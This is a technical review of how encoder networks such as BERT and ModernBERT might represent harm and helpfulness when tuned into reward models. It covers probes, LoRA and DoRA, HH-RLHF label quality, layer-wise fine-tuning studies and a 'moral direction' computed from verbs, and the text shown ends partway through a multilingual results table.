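# Where preference judgments are represented in encoder networks, and whether light fine-tuning captures values

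## Reward models, encoder layers and probes

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a reply and returns a single number estimating how much people would like that reply. Developers train it on preference pairs, each made up of two replies to the same prompt, one marked as chosen and the other as rejected. They use the scores to pick the best of several candidate replies, or as the training signal in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a chatbot to write replies that score well, even if the scores favour the wrong thing.

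Most reward models are large decoders, the kind of transformer network that also runs chatbots. A developer can instead start from an encoder, a usually much smaller transformer built for reading text, and train only a small fraction of its weights. The attraction is mainly lower running costs. Pan (2025), in *Tiny Reward Models*, points out that a system that scores many candidates each time someone uses it must run the reward model repeatedly, which makes a network of 400 million weights much more attractive than one of 70 billion.

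An encoder is not originally trained to judge replies. If a little extra training makes it a passable judge of harm and helpfulness, some of its layers may already have represented the relevant distinctions of meaning, so that the extra training only had to connect them to the score. Alternatively, the encoder may have learned to use a simpler feature that correlates with the labels, such as the length of a reply or a stock apology. Distinguishing these explanations requires examining individual layers. Most studies that have done this for reward models used decoders, so applying their results to encoders requires accounting for the differences between the two kinds of network.

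### From text to score

An encoder first splits the text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and gives each one a vector, a list of numbers. A stack of layers then revises these vectors. In each layer, an attention step updates each token's vector with information from other tokens, and a small network then revises each vector separately. The vector a layer computes for a token is the token's hidden state at that layer. *BERT* (Devlin, Chang and colleagues, 2018) introduced Google's encoder of the same name. Its larger version has 24 layers, and each hidden state has 1,024 numbers.

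Each token in an encoder can attend to the text before and after it, while each token in a decoder can attend only to the text before it. When a decoder processes a prompt followed by a reply, its hidden states for the prompt therefore can't depend on the reply, whereas an encoder's do. Findings about which token in a decoder holds a piece of information probably won't carry over to an encoder, though findings about which layer holds it might.

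BERT was trained on books and Wikipedia to predict a hidden 15% of the tokens from the rest, and to predict whether one passage followed another in the original text. ModernBERT, a newer encoder introduced in *Smarter, Better, Faster, Longer* (Warner, Chaffin and colleagues, 2024), was trained on 2 trillion tokens and accepts up to 8,192 at once, enough for a long conversation.

Scoring a text requires combining its many hidden states into one vector, which is called pooling. BERT puts a special token at the front of every input and uses that token's final hidden state. The usual alternative is to average over all tokens. The choice matters when studying an encoder before fine-tuning. Devlin and colleagues warn in a footnote that the front token's vector is not yet a meaningful representation of the sentence, because it has been trained only on the passage-order exercise. A researcher who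 looked only at that vector could miss a distinction that the other tokens carry. Decoder reward models normally use the last token because it is the only one that can attend to the whole text.

In *Preference learning in shades of gray*, Oprea and Bâra (2026) describe the steps for an encoder: join the prompt and reply into one text, encode it, pool the result into a vector h, and use the reward head to multiply h by a vector of learned weights w.

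r = w · h

In BERT-large, w has only 1,024 numbers. It gives a weighted sum of what the pooled vector already contains, which depends only on how far the vector extends along one direction. Anything that affects the score must therefore show up along that direction by the last layer.

### Learning from pairs

Nobody tells the network what score a reply deserves. It gets only the comparison, and the standard way to learn from comparisons is a formula that Bradley and Terry published in 1952, which *SparseRM* (2025) describes as the mainstream choice for reward models. It turns the gap between two scores into a probability that people prefer the chosen reply:

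P = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_chosen − r_rejected))

Training minimizes the loss, −ln P, where P is the predicted probability that the chosen reply is preferred. Suppose the chosen reply scores 1.2 and the rejected one 0.4. The gap is 0.8, so P is about 0.69 and the loss is about 0.37. If the two scores were swapped, P would be about 0.31 and the loss about 1.17, so training makes much stronger corrections on pairs that the network has in the wrong order. Adding 100 to both scores would leave the gap and the loss unchanged. A score therefore has no meaning by itself, and a reply with a high score may still be bad if it was only better than worse replies.

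Researchers usually report pairwise accuracy, the share of pairs in which the chosen reply gets the higher score. Random guessing gives 50%. This measure ignores the size of the gap between the two scores, which can be informative. In *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022) checked whether their decoder reward models were right as often as the formula predicts for each size of gap. Models trained on helpfulness alone matched the formula very well, while those trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness were slightly under-confident.

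### Training a small part of the network

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight in the encoder as well as the reward head. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu, Shen and colleagues (2021), in *LoRA*, developed at Microsoft, leaves the pretrained weights alone and learns a correction to some of the weight matrices:

W′ = W + BA

Here W is a pretrained matrix, B is tall and thin, and A is short and wide. The product BA has the same dimensions as W but low rank, so it can shift the layer's output along only a few directions. B starts at zero, so training begins from exactly the pretrained network. After training, the developer can add BA into W, so the tuned network runs as fast as the original.

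A matrix of 1,024 by 1,024 has 1,048,576 weights. A rank-8 LoRA correction to it needs one matrix of 1,024 by 8 and another of 8 by 1,024, which together have 16,384 weights, about 1.6% of the original. Correcting two attention matrices in each of 24 layers takes 786,432 weights. This matches the 0.8 million trained weights that Hu and colleagues list for RoBERTa-large, an encoder with 355 million weights and the same dimensions as the larger BERT. On GLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, RoBERTa-large averaged 89.0 with LoRA and 88.9 with full fine-tuning. DeBERTa XXL, a bigger encoder, averaged 91.3 with LoRA and 91.1 with full fine-tuning. These results show that small corrections can redirect an encoder about as well as retraining all of it, though none of the tests involves preferences between replies.

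DoRA is a variant that separates how large a weight matrix is from where it points. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *DoRA*, treat each column of the matrix as a length and a direction. They train the lengths directly, as a vector m, and use LoRA for the directions:

W′ = m · (W + BA) / ‖W + BA‖

The double bars stand for the length of each column, so the fraction contains only directions. Liu and colleagues separated length from direction because of a pattern they found in a vision-and-language model. Full fine-tuning often changed a column's direction a lot and its length little, or the reverse, whereas LoRA tended to change the two in proportion. They suspected that learning both at once was too hard for LoRA. Separating them raised results on commonsense reasoning by 3.7 points for the 7-billion-weight LLaMA decoder, but by only 1.0 for the 13-billion version. The separation adds few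 weights. *ChainDoRA* (2026), which proposes a way to shrink these corrections further, gives the total as r(d_in + d_out) weights plus the vector of lengths. For the matrix above, that means 17,408 weights instead of 16,384.

Layer freezing is a cruder method in which the developer leaves some layers, usually the lower ones, unchanged from pretraining and trains the others. Pan froze lower layers of ModernBERT to keep its general knowledge of language, and combined this with DoRA in some runs.

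These methods give only weak evidence about where preference judgments are represented. If an encoder becomes a good reward model with its lower half frozen, the frozen layers must pass on enough information for the upper layers to use. But the upper layers may have learned to distinguish harmful from harmless during fine-tuning, so the frozen layers need not already represent that distinction. Applying LoRA at every depth gives even less evidence about location.

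### Reading a layer with a probe

The more direct tool is a probe, a small classifier that a researcher trains on a network's hidden states without changing the network. Alain and Bengio (2016), in *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes*, proposed fitting a probe to every layer and compared probes to thermometers placed at many points.

To find where an encoder represents harm, a researcher would collect replies that people have labelled harmful or harmless, run them through the encoder, and save the pooled hidden state after each layer. They would then fit a linear classifier for each layer that predicts the label from that hidden state, and measure its accuracy on replies it has not seen. Harm becomes easy to read from the hidden state at the layers where accuracy rises.

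Such a curve shows only how easy the information is to read at each layer. Each layer computes only from the output of the layer below, so the full set of hidden states can never gain information about the text from one layer to the next. Yet probes often do better at higher layers. In ResNet-50, an image classifier, Alain and Bengio found that the error of their probes fell from 94% after the first block of layers to 31% after the last. The lower layers also contained the information, but in a form that a linear classifier couldn't use. So a claim that layer 15 of an encoder "represents" harm should mean only that information about harm is easy to read there.

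Probing preference pairs requires a slight change in method, because a label such as "chosen" describes a comparison, not a single text. One option is to subtract the rejected reply's hidden state from the chosen reply's and fit the classifier to the difference. The predicted probability that the chosen reply is preferred is then 1 / (1 + e^(−w·(h_chosen − h_rejected))), which is the Bradley-Terry formula with a linear reward head. A reward head trained on a frozen encoder is therefore a linear probe for preference at the last layer, and a preference probe at layer 10 is a reward model with the layers above 10 removed.

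A probe's accuracy also needs a baseline. In *Probing Classifiers*, Belinkov (2021) gives the example of a probe that scores 87.8. Whether that is high or low depends on the score from always guessing the more common label, or from probing a network with random weights. A random network can be a strong baseline. Alain and Bengio found that in a small network for handwritten digits, untrained layers alone cut the probe's error from 8% to 2%. Probes can also mislead in other ways, some serious enough to overturn a published result.

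### The labels in HH-RLHF

Many reward models, including encoders, are trained on HH-RLHF, the public set of preference pairs that Bai and colleagues collected at Anthropic. The labellers were crowdworkers, mostly US-based people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, with others from the freelance site Upwork. They chatted with language models and at each turn picked one of two replies. In the helpfulness task, they asked for advice or help with a piece of text and picked the more helpful and honest reply. In the harmlessness task, they tried to provoke the model into bad behaviour and picked the *more harmful* reply, so training treats the other reply as the chosen one.

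| Batch | Helpfulness pairs | Harmlessness pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Replies from the first model | 44,000 | 42,000 |
| Best of several replies, as picked by an early reward model | 52,000 | 2,000 |
| Replies from models trained with RLHF | 22,000 | none |

That makes about 162,000 pairs, 73% of them about helpfulness. At least early on, roughly 20 workers supplied about 80% of the preference data.

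For HH-RLHF, Anthropic deliberately left "helpful" and "harmful" undefined and let crowdworkers follow their intuition. It told them that lying isn't helpful but didn't expect them to check facts, and they often preferred replies with broken web links. When the researchers labelled about 320 of the pairs themselves, they agreed with the crowdworkers about 63% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. This figure doesn't measure how often the workers agreed with one another. Bai and colleagues called the agreement poor and suspected that the sample was an unlucky one. Still, it suggests that a reward model which does much better than 63% on these pairs has learned something about these particular workers that a careful outsider's labels would not have reflected.

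The harmlessness labels also often favor bad responses. For *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) read about 4,200 of the conversations that count as the harmless choice and sorted them by hand. In 11.8%, the model declined for safety reasons or explained what was wrong with the request. In 44.5%, it was harmless only because it failed, for instance by repeating the question or producing nonsense, so a network that fits these labels perfectly will sometimes reward nonsense. The remaining 43.7% were harmful and were chosen because the alternative was worse. The sorting depends on the auditors' judgment, but the categories are coarse enough that disagreements over borderline cases can't explain most of this result.

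Bai and colleagues found that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did much worse than chance on the other, though training on a mixture largely fixed this. "Preference" in HH-RLHF therefore covers at least two judgments, and a single accuracy score for the whole dataset can hide a failure on either.

### Three questions about a layer and a score

Experiments on reward models often get summed up as showing that a network "captures" some value. They may be answering any of these:

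1. Can a probe read the distinction from a layer?
2. Does the reward score depend on it?
3. Does it still decide the score when surface features, such as length, formatting or stock phrases, point the other way?

A distinction can be readable in one reward model and nearly absent from another. Huo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing Preference Representations*, fitted linear probes to the last layer of many decoder reward models. For UltraRM-13B, the probe told harmful replies from harmless ones with 54.5% accuracy, probably not far from always guessing the more common label. The same test on an ordinary chat model of that size gave 78.1%. On helpfulness, UltraRM-13B scored higher, with 74.5% against the chat model's 61.3%. Reward training may be able to make one distinction harder to read and another easier, although these two networks could also differ in other ways.

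A probe can read a property from a network's hidden states even if the network's output doesn't depend on it. In a toy encoder, the pooled vector might have just two numbers, the first tracking harm and the second tracking length, and the reward head might give them weights of 0 and 1. A probe could then read harm perfectly, although harm would have no effect on the score. The same can happen in a real network with 1,024 numbers, where it is harder to see. Belinkov treats this as a main limitation of probing, because a probe finds a correlation between hidden states and a property but doesn't show whether the network's output relies on that property. Testing for reliance requires an intervention, such as removing the distinction from the hidden states and seeing whether the scores change.

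Scores alone don't settle the question either. In an example from Huo and colleagues, a decoder reward model scored a short, correct answer about mitochondria at 1.23 and a long, inaccurate one at −0.92. These scores are consistent with good judgment, but a model that only penalized length would have ranked the answers the same way. Huo and colleagues propose measuring how close a reply's hidden state lies to clusters of, for example, harmful or verbose replies, and treating closeness as a sign of what the score relies on. But closeness is still a property of the hidden state, so the toy encoder would pass this check for harm as easily as it passed the probe.

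Researchers can test whether a reward model captures values, rather than surface features, by finding or writing pairs in which the better reply looks worse, such as a brief, safe answer and a long, polished, dangerous one. A reward model that relies on length, as many do, will get these pairs wrong even if it scores well on ordinary pairs, where the better reply usually looks better too.

Bai and colleagues found such a case in two replies to a question about how US presidential elections work. In one, the writer admits to not knowing and suggests a web search. The other is a fluent explanation with errors, such as a total of 270 electors (there are 538, and 270 is the majority needed to win). Their reward models strongly preferred the fluent reply, even though they got 86% of that whole set of comparisons right. The test is imperfect because the honest reply is also useless, so helpfulness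 as well as polish favored the fluent one. In addition, people had written both replies, while the reward models had trained only on text from language models. Good conflict pairs are hard to write because the two replies must differ only on the surface.

Even a reward model that clearly passed this test could have other faults. The test covers only the surface features that someone thought to reverse, so a score that ignores length may still depend on a tone of concern. It also takes the labels as given, so a reward model could pass by consistently predicting, however the replies are worded, which ones a few dozen American crowdworkers in 2021 or 2022 would find less bad. It gives equal weight to a rude joke and a plan for violence unless the pairs grade severity, which those in HH-RLHF don't. Finally, the test uses existing replies, whereas training pushes a chatbot towards new ones that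 score higher. Bai and colleagues found that their reward models became much less reliable as training pushed scores very high.

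## Where BERT holds linguistic information and which layers fine-tuning changes

Most of what researchers know about encoder layers comes from studying BERT on tasks in grammar and basic meaning, such as telling nouns from verbs. These tasks don't test which reply people would prefer, but the findings are still relevant to reward models, because a judgment of harm has to draw on the same hidden states and because fine-tuning BERT into a reward model is much like fine-tuning it into a parser or question-answerer.

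### A map of the layers

In *BERT Rediscovers the Classical NLP Pipeline*, Tenney, Das and Pavlick (2019) mapped where BERT holds linguistic information, and later work either builds on their account or disputes it. They kept BERT's pretrained weights fixed and trained probes on eight labelling tasks. Each probe received only the hidden states of one or two words or phrases, so any information it used about the rest of the sentence had to be in those vectors.

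The simplest task was labelling parts of speech. Others covered types of phrase, grammatical dependencies between words, and kinds of named entity (person, city, organisation). Semantic roles (who did what to whom) and coreference (whether "she" and "the doctor" are the same person) were further from grammar. The last two tasks were labelling the properties of a participant in an event, such as whether it acted deliberately, and labelling the relation between two things, such as cause and effect.

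Tenney and colleagues assigned each task a depth in two ways. In one, the probe read a weighted average of all the layers and learned the weights, which show where it found the most useful information. In the other, they trained a series of probes, giving the first only the input word vectors, the next layer 1 as well, and so on up the network. If Δ_l is the gain in score from adding layer l, then

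expected layer = Σ l·Δ_l / Σ Δ_l

Suppose the score rises by 6 points when layer 1 is added, by 3 with layer 2 and by 1 with layer 10. The expected layer is (6 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 10) / 10 = 2.2, even though the hardest examples needed layer 10.

In the 24-layer BERT, information about parts of speech appeared earliest, followed by phrases, dependencies, semantic roles and coreference. Older language software ran separate programs for these tasks in roughly this order, hence the "pipeline" in the paper's title. The order was similar in the 12-layer BERT, at about the same relative depths, so a result at layer 16 of 24 is a reason to look near layer 8 of 12.

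For preference judgments, the spread of information across layers is probably more useful to know than the order in which it appears. Information about grammar was concentrated in a few layers, but information about meaning was spread out. For participant properties and relations, the learned weights were close to uniform and the probes improved gradually across nearly all layers. Judging harm seems more like these tasks than like identifying parts of speech, so there may be no single layer that holds information about harm.

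The two measures also pointed to different depths. The biggest gains mostly came in layers 1 to 7, while the learned weights were concentrated in layers 9 to 20. Tenney and colleagues attribute the early gains to shortcuts, since shallow statistics are enough to guess many of the labels. A probe for harm could easily show the same pattern. Insults and the names of weapons might let it sort most replies by layer 5, while replies that are harmful only in light of the prompt need many more layers. Average accuracy would level off early, and a researcher might conclude that BERT represents harm at layer 5.

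### Problems with the pipeline reading

Even in the original study, some individual sentences broke the order. In one about a baseball player who "smoked toronto in the playoffs", probes on the lower layers labelled Toronto as a place. The label changed to an organisation (the team) only after the probes had identified Toronto as the thing that got smoked, which is supposedly the later step.

A more damaging objection is that the results depend on the test sentences. Slobodkin, Choshen and Abend (2021), in *Mediators in Determining what Processing BERT Performs First*, reproduced the earlier results but suspected that depth partly reflects how much text a label depends on. They measured this as the distance between the first and last token involved, and used it to sort the examples for seven of the tasks. Among examples of similar length, dependencies always had a lower expected layer than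 named entities. But the order reversed when the dependency examples all spanned at least 9 tokens and the entity examples only 3 to 5. By varying the mix of lengths, they could get 196 different rankings of the seven tasks.

The same problem would arise in comparing harm with helpfulness. A slur is a single word, but judging whether an answer helps usually requires the question and most of the answer. If helpfulness became readable at a higher layer than harm, the cause could be the length of the relevant text rather than the kind of judgment. A researcher would first have to match examples on that length, which is hard when nobody has marked which words made a reply harmful.

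*What's so special about BERT's layers?* (2020) found a similar order in a Dutch BERT and a multilingual one, with the most informative layers generally early in the second half of the network. But the learned layer weights had several peaks and valleys, and the paper advises against relying on the output of a single best layer. *A Hierarchical and Attentional Analysis of Argument Structure Constructions in BERT* (2026) found that a property of a whole sentence can become readable from single tokens very early in the network. Probes for the sentence's overall pattern of who does what to whom were near the 25% accuracy expected from guessing at layer 1, but above 90% from layer 2 through layer 12.

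Information that depends on more context tends to become readable in higher layers, but this tendency is too loose to predict the layer at which information about harm becomes readable.

### What fine-tuning changes

Tenney and colleagues studied BERT before any fine-tuning. *What Happens To BERT Embeddings During Fine-tuning?* (Merchant, Rahimtoroghi and colleagues, 2020) compared the 12-layer version before and after full fine-tuning on three tasks: MNLI (deciding whether one sentence follows from another), SQuAD (finding the words in a passage that answer a question), and dependency parsing (identifying the grammatical links between words).

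They first repeated the eight probing tasks. The table gives pretrained BERT's score on each task and the change from that score, in points, for a probe that sees only the input word vectors and for each fine-tuned network.

| Probing task | Pretrained BERT | Word vectors only | After MNLI | After SQuAD | After parsing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 97.5 | −9.0 | −0.2 | −1.5 | −0.2 |
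| Phrase types | 84.4 | −24.1 | −2.2 | +0.1 | +4.4 |
| Dependencies | 95.5 | −15.6 | −0.5 | −2.5 | +0.2 |
| Named entities | 96.2 | −6.6 | −0.3 | −1.0 | −0.6 |
| Semantic roles | 92.9 | −13.6 | −0.4 | −2.9 | −0.5 |
| Coreference | 95.7 | −5.8 | −0.5 | −0.8 | −1.2 |
| Participant properties | 84.6 | −6.6 | −0.7 | −0.4 | −1.2 |
| Relations | 79.5 | −20.7 | −0.8 | −0.4 | −2.5 |

Most of the losses from fine-tuning are small, and repeated fine-tuning runs themselves differed by about 0.7 points. Yet earlier behavioural tests had shown that networks fine-tuned on such tasks often predict from crude cues, such as how many words two sentences share, rather than from grammar. The grammatical information was still in the networks, but their predictions may not have used it, as with information about harm in the toy encoder.

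A probe only detects the property it was trained on, so Merchant and colleagues also used representational similarity analysis. They measured the similarity between every pair of 5,000 tokens in both the pretrained and the fine-tuned network. The correlation between the two sets of similarities shows how far a layer has kept its arrangement of tokens. After MNLI training, the correlation was still 0.84 at the second-to-last layer. The SQuAD network stayed close to the original up to layer 7 and then diverged steeply, while the parser diverged from layer 4 or 5.

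They then restricted the network to test whether these changes mattered for performance. When they froze layers from the bottom up, accuracy on MNLI dropped significantly only once the freezing reached the last two layers. Performance on SQuAD dropped when three or fewer layers could still change, and parsing got worse after even fewer layers were frozen. They also removed the upper layers and fine-tuned the rest. Three layers nearly matched the full network on MNLI and five did on SQuAD, but parsing needed more.

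BERT can learn MNLI with most of its lower layers frozen, and also with nine of its twelve layers missing. These results make it hard to locate the task in particular layers, because the layers BERT uses depend on which ones the developer makes available.

Fine-tuning on parsing changes more of BERT's layers than fine-tuning on MNLI or SQuAD, even though probes can already read a lot of grammar from the pretrained model. Merchant and colleagues suggest that building a whole tree of links takes more layers than identifying single links. The difference may also come partly from training, since they ran 20 passes over the parsing data and only the usual few over MNLI and SQuAD. Either way, a high probe score for harm in a pretrained encoder wouldn't guarantee that changing the top few layers is enough to make the best use of that information.

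A shallow change does not show that fine-tuning has found the right feature, since the top layers might connect the score to a stock apology as easily as to harm.

### Text unlike the training data

Merchant and colleagues then ran the similarity analysis on different kinds of text. The hidden states of the MNLI and SQuAD networks differed from those of pretrained BERT much more on unseen examples from their own datasets than on random Wikipedia sentences. The pattern was similar for single sentences or questions from the two datasets, so it wasn't just an effect of feeding in two texts at once.

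This matters for a reward model because its reward head is trained on hidden states that fine-tuning has adjusted. Suppose an encoder fine-tuned on chatty advice has to score a reply that is mostly code. If the hidden states for that reply stay near their pretrained positions, fine-tuning has done less to separate good replies like it from bad ones. The reward head still returns a score, and the problem can't be detected from the score alone. RLHF makes such cases likely because it pushes a chatbot towards replies that the preference data didn't contain.

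The experiment is only suggestive here because Merchant and colleagues measured how far the hidden states moved on Wikipedia sentences, not whether the networks' answers got worse. Wikipedia was also part of BERT's pretraining data, so the results might differ for text unlike the data from either stage of training. And a reply can still get the right score when its hidden state barely moves, if pretraining already put that state on the right side of the decision boundary. Pairwise accuracy on the new kind of reply would be a more direct test.

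### How labelled groups move apart

Merchant and colleagues showed how much fine-tuning changes each layer, but not how those changes help with the task. In *A Closer Look at How Fine-tuning Changes BERT*, Zhou and Srikumar (2021) studied the geometry of the hidden states, using five BERT networks of 2 to 12 layers and five classification tasks. They sorted the hidden states into non-overlapping clusters that each contained a single label. A linear classifier can separate the labels if there is only one cluster per label, while extra clusters mean that the examples of some label are scattered.

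In the last layer of the smallest network, part-of-speech examples formed 3,936 clusters before fine-tuning and 20 afterwards. In the 12-layer network, the labels in four of the five tasks were already linearly separable before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning still pushed them further apart, and Zhou and Srikumar suggest that the wider gaps allow for more classifiers that work on new examples.

Widening one set of gaps can narrow another. They took a task that sorts prepositions by what they mean and measured the gaps between its labels after fine-tuning on various tasks:

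| Fine-tuned on | Average change in gap | Probe accuracy on the preposition task |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 87.75% |
| The same task | +5.29 | 89.58% |
| A closely related preposition task | +1.02 | 88.53% |
| Parts of speech | −1.68 | 83.24% |

Part-of-speech training gives all prepositions one label, so it groups together prepositions that the other task needs to distinguish. Training on helpfulness alone could plausibly group together harmful and harmless answers in the same way, since fluent answers to dangerous and safe questions may both count as helpful. That would fit Bai and colleagues' finding that reward models trained mainly on either helpfulness or harmlessness did worse than chance on the other, though they worked with decoders and didn't examine the layers.

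Zhou and Srikumar also compared the distances between labels before and after fine-tuning. Even in the higher layers, the two sets of distances had a correlation above 0.5, which they take to mean that fine-tuning largely preserves the labels' relative positions. "Largely" is too strong if the correlation is only slightly above 0.5, but even that would rule out an arbitrary rearrangement. The measure wouldn't work with only two labels, harmful and harmless, because there is only one distance between them, so a researcher would need several categories of harm.

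The groups also shifted differently in the training and test examples. For the preposition task in one of the 4-layer networks, the correlation between training and test distances fell from 0.82 to 0.44, and accuracy fell from 86.3% to 85.1%. This was the only case in which fine-tuning lowered accuracy, so the link between the two drops is a guess, as Zhou and Srikumar acknowledge. The possible link is still a reason to measure a reward model's layers on pairs it hasn't trained on.

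### Scoring a whole text

A reward model gives one score to a whole text, so the best comparison is probably with tasks that also give one answer for the whole input. In *Quantifying the Contextualization of Word Representations with Semantic Class Probing*, Zhao, Dufter and colleagues (2020) fine-tuned the 12-layer BERT on two such tasks, classifying the sentiment of film reviews and detecting whether two sentences are paraphrases, and on two tasks that label individual words. They then probed for the kind of thing a word refers to, such as whether "Apple" is a company or a food. The top layers changed most, as in the other studies, but the whole-text tasks changed them less than the word-level tasks did.

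Zhao and colleagues suggest this is because the whole-text tasks train only on the front token's vector, while the word-level tasks train on every token. If so, fine-tuning might change word vectors more in an encoder reward model that averages over all tokens than in one that scores the front token, even with the same preference pairs.

They also found that probes fitted before fine-tuning can greatly understate what the tuned network still encodes. At layer 11, probes fitted to pretrained BERT scored 0.835. The same probes scored 0.072 on the network fine-tuned for part-of-speech tagging, but new probes fitted to that network scored 0.735. Most of the information had survived in a different form, so a researcher has to refit a harm probe after preference training before concluding that harm has become harder to read from the network.

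### Newer encoders, sentiment and hate speech

All of these fine-tuning studies used BERT. In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 pretrained models, including newer ones. Most were decoders, but the set also included two sizes of BERT, as well as DeBERTa-v3-large, an encoder that some developers use for reward models. In English, the probes could identify inflections such as the past tense at every layer, with accuracy near 0.9 or above. They could easily identify the word itself in early layers, but their accuracy fell in later ones, most steeply in the encoders.

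The evidence doesn't establish that an encoder's upper layers discard wording and keep meaning, so we can't assume that a reward head is protected from stock phrases. Li and Subramani also gave each word form a random label and trained control probes to predict those labels. The probes for word identity did hardly better than these controls, so much of their accuracy may have come from memorization. Fine-tuning could also make a phrase easy to decode again if it helps predict the preferred reply.

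Li and Subramani shifted hidden states from one grammatical form towards another, for example from "-ed" to "-ing", and checked whether a probe's prediction changed. In most networks it did. In DeBERTa, the shift suddenly became less effective about three quarters of the way up, although probes could still identify the form there. A layer where probes easily detect harm may therefore be a poor place to try to change how the network represents it.

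The last layer is often not the best for general-purpose uses of hidden states, such as sorting or matching texts. *Layer by Layer* (2025) found that in BERT and other architectures, some intermediate layer, often near the middle, beat the last layer on nearly every task, with average gains of 2% to 16%. In decoders, *Probing Transformer Representations Layer by Layer, Module by Module* (2026) found that the best layer was about 60% of the way through the network on average, and *LLaMAs Have Feelings Too* (2025) found that positive and negative sentiment was most readable in the middle layers. The choice of method can also matter. *Reading Between the Layers* (2026) computes a separate curve for each combination of model, dataset, task, pooling method and probe type. This is a sensible precaution, given how easily Slobodkin and colleagues reversed a ranking.

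Of these subjects, hate speech is the closest to harm. *HatePrototypes* (2025) describes a classifier that can work at any layer of BERT. It averages the hidden states of hateful training texts and, separately, those of other training texts, then compares a new text with both averages. Processing stops at the first layer where the text is closer to one average than to the other by a set margin. This variable depth suits a judgment with many easy cases better than one fixed layer would, but a wide margin at layer 3 could equally come from a slur that someone is quoting to condemn it.

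### The missing study of an encoder reward model

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have probed each layer of an encoder trained on preference pairs. In the closest work, Huo and colleagues compared the layers of a reward model to choose one for their probes, and the top layer consistently did best. In pretrained networks, by contrast, the peaks are at middle depth. The difference probably arises because the reward head takes its input from the last layer, so reward training acts on that layer directly. An encoder's best layer for preference might move upwards in the same way during training.

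Results on language tasks suggest that full fine-tuning on preference pairs will probably change an encoder's upper layers most and leave most grammatical information readable. They also suggest that information about harm will probably build up over many layers, with crude cases readable at much earlier layers than subtle ones.

These studies don't establish which layer represents preference judgments, or that preference training is as shallow as fine-tuning on MNLI. A preference label can depend on facts, tone and the prompt together, and replies are often much longer than the sentences in these experiments. The fine-tuning studies also updated all the weights, except where they froze whole layers. LoRA makes only a low-rank change to each matrix it adapts, and might distribute the changes differently across layers.

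## Moral and wellbeing judgments read from pretrained encoders

Several researchers have tested whether encoders that had not been trained on preference pairs distinguish good conduct from bad. Others trained encoders on a simpler kind of pair, in which one everyday event is more pleasant than another. Nearly all of this work used the last layer's output, so it is better evidence of whether the information is present than of where it first appears.

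### An axis computed from verbs

The best-known result is the "moral direction" that Schramowski, Turan and colleagues (2021) reported for BERT-large in *Large Pre-trained Language Models Contain Human-like Biases*. They started with 64 verbs (54 according to their methods section). Twenty-four are clearly positive, such as "smile" and "volunteer", and 24 are clearly negative, such as "murder" and "slander". The other 16 are mostly verbs like "eat" and "go", whose goodness depends on the rest of the sentence.

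Each verb was put into ten questions, including "Should I …?", "Is it okay to …?" and "Is it polite to …?". Each question was turned into a vector, and the ten vectors were averaged into one per verb to reduce the effect of any one question's wording.

Principal component analysis (PCA) then finds the direction along which these vectors vary most, called the first principal component. The second component is the direction of greatest remaining variation at right angles to the first, and so on. PCA doesn't use labels, so nothing in the calculation says what a component should mean. In this case the first component, m, accounted for 25.64% of the variation among the verbs. Any phrase with vector u then gets the score

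score = u · m

which Schramowski and colleagues divided by the largest absolute score, that of "kill people", to put the results between −1 and 1. The formula has the same form as a reward head. The difference is that m comes from the spread of the verbs, whereas a reward head learns its weights from preferences.

To see whether the axis matched human judgment, they put 117 yes-or-no questions to 29 students in Darmstadt and to 234 crowdworkers in ten countries. The scores had a correlation of 0.78 with the students' answers and 0.79 with the crowdworkers'. The second and third components had almost none. Here are some of the phrases, with the human answers rescaled so that −1 means everyone said no and 1 means everyone said yes:

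| Phrase | BERT score | Students | Crowdworkers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Killing people | −1.0 | −1.0 | −0.8 |
| Killing time | 0.4 | 0.3 | 0.1 |
| Helping | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
| Helping old people | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Helping a thief | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.6 |
| Eating meat | −0.6 | 0.0 | 0.8 |
| Having a gun to defend myself | −0.7 | −0.7 | 0.0 |

The two "killing" phrases show that the score doesn't depend on the verb alone. But "helping old people" scores lower than plain "helping", which is hard to defend on any moral view. A correlation of 0.78 means that the axis accounts for about 61% of the variation in the students' answers, so it could make quite a few such errors.

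### Supervision in the choice of verbs and vectors

PCA uses no labels, but choosing 24 verbs from each extreme is a way of labelling them. This makes it much less clear that good versus bad is the main thing BERT represents about actions. Suppose that good and bad verbs lie a distance d apart along some direction, and that a share p of the verbs are bad. The separation then contributes p(1 − p)d² to the variance in that direction. This is 0.25d² when half the verbs are bad but only 0.09d² when one in ten is, and in the second case some other difference between the verbs may well account for more variance.

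Schramowski and colleagues tested this by drawing three random sets of 64 verbs from the 1,000 most common in English. The first components of these sets correlated with the human answers at 0.64, 0.60 and −0.01. The two high correlations are arguably more impressive than the 0.78, since nobody had picked those verbs for their moral content. Together, the three results suggest that good versus bad is often one of the largest differences between ordinary verbs in this space, but not reliably the largest.

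The vectors also relied on some supervision, because Schramowski and colleagues used Sentence-BERT, a version of BERT trained further on pairs of sentences so that sentences with similar meanings get similar vectors. Hämmerl, Deiseroth and colleagues (2022), in *Speaking Multiple Languages Affects the Moral Bias of Language Models*, tested how much this further training mattered. They translated the verbs and questions into four other languages and used a separate encoder for each language. They computed the axis first from the plain encoder's averaged token vectors, and again after tuning the encoder on the sentence-inference task MNLI. The table gives the correlation with the crowdworkers' answers from the original study.

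| Language | Plain encoder, averaged tokens | After MNLI tuning |
|---|---|---|
| English | −0.13 | 0.86 |
| Arabic | 0.46 | 0.76 |
| Czech | 0.07 | 0.81 |
| German | 0.10 | 0.84 |
| Chinese | 0.70 | 0.80 |

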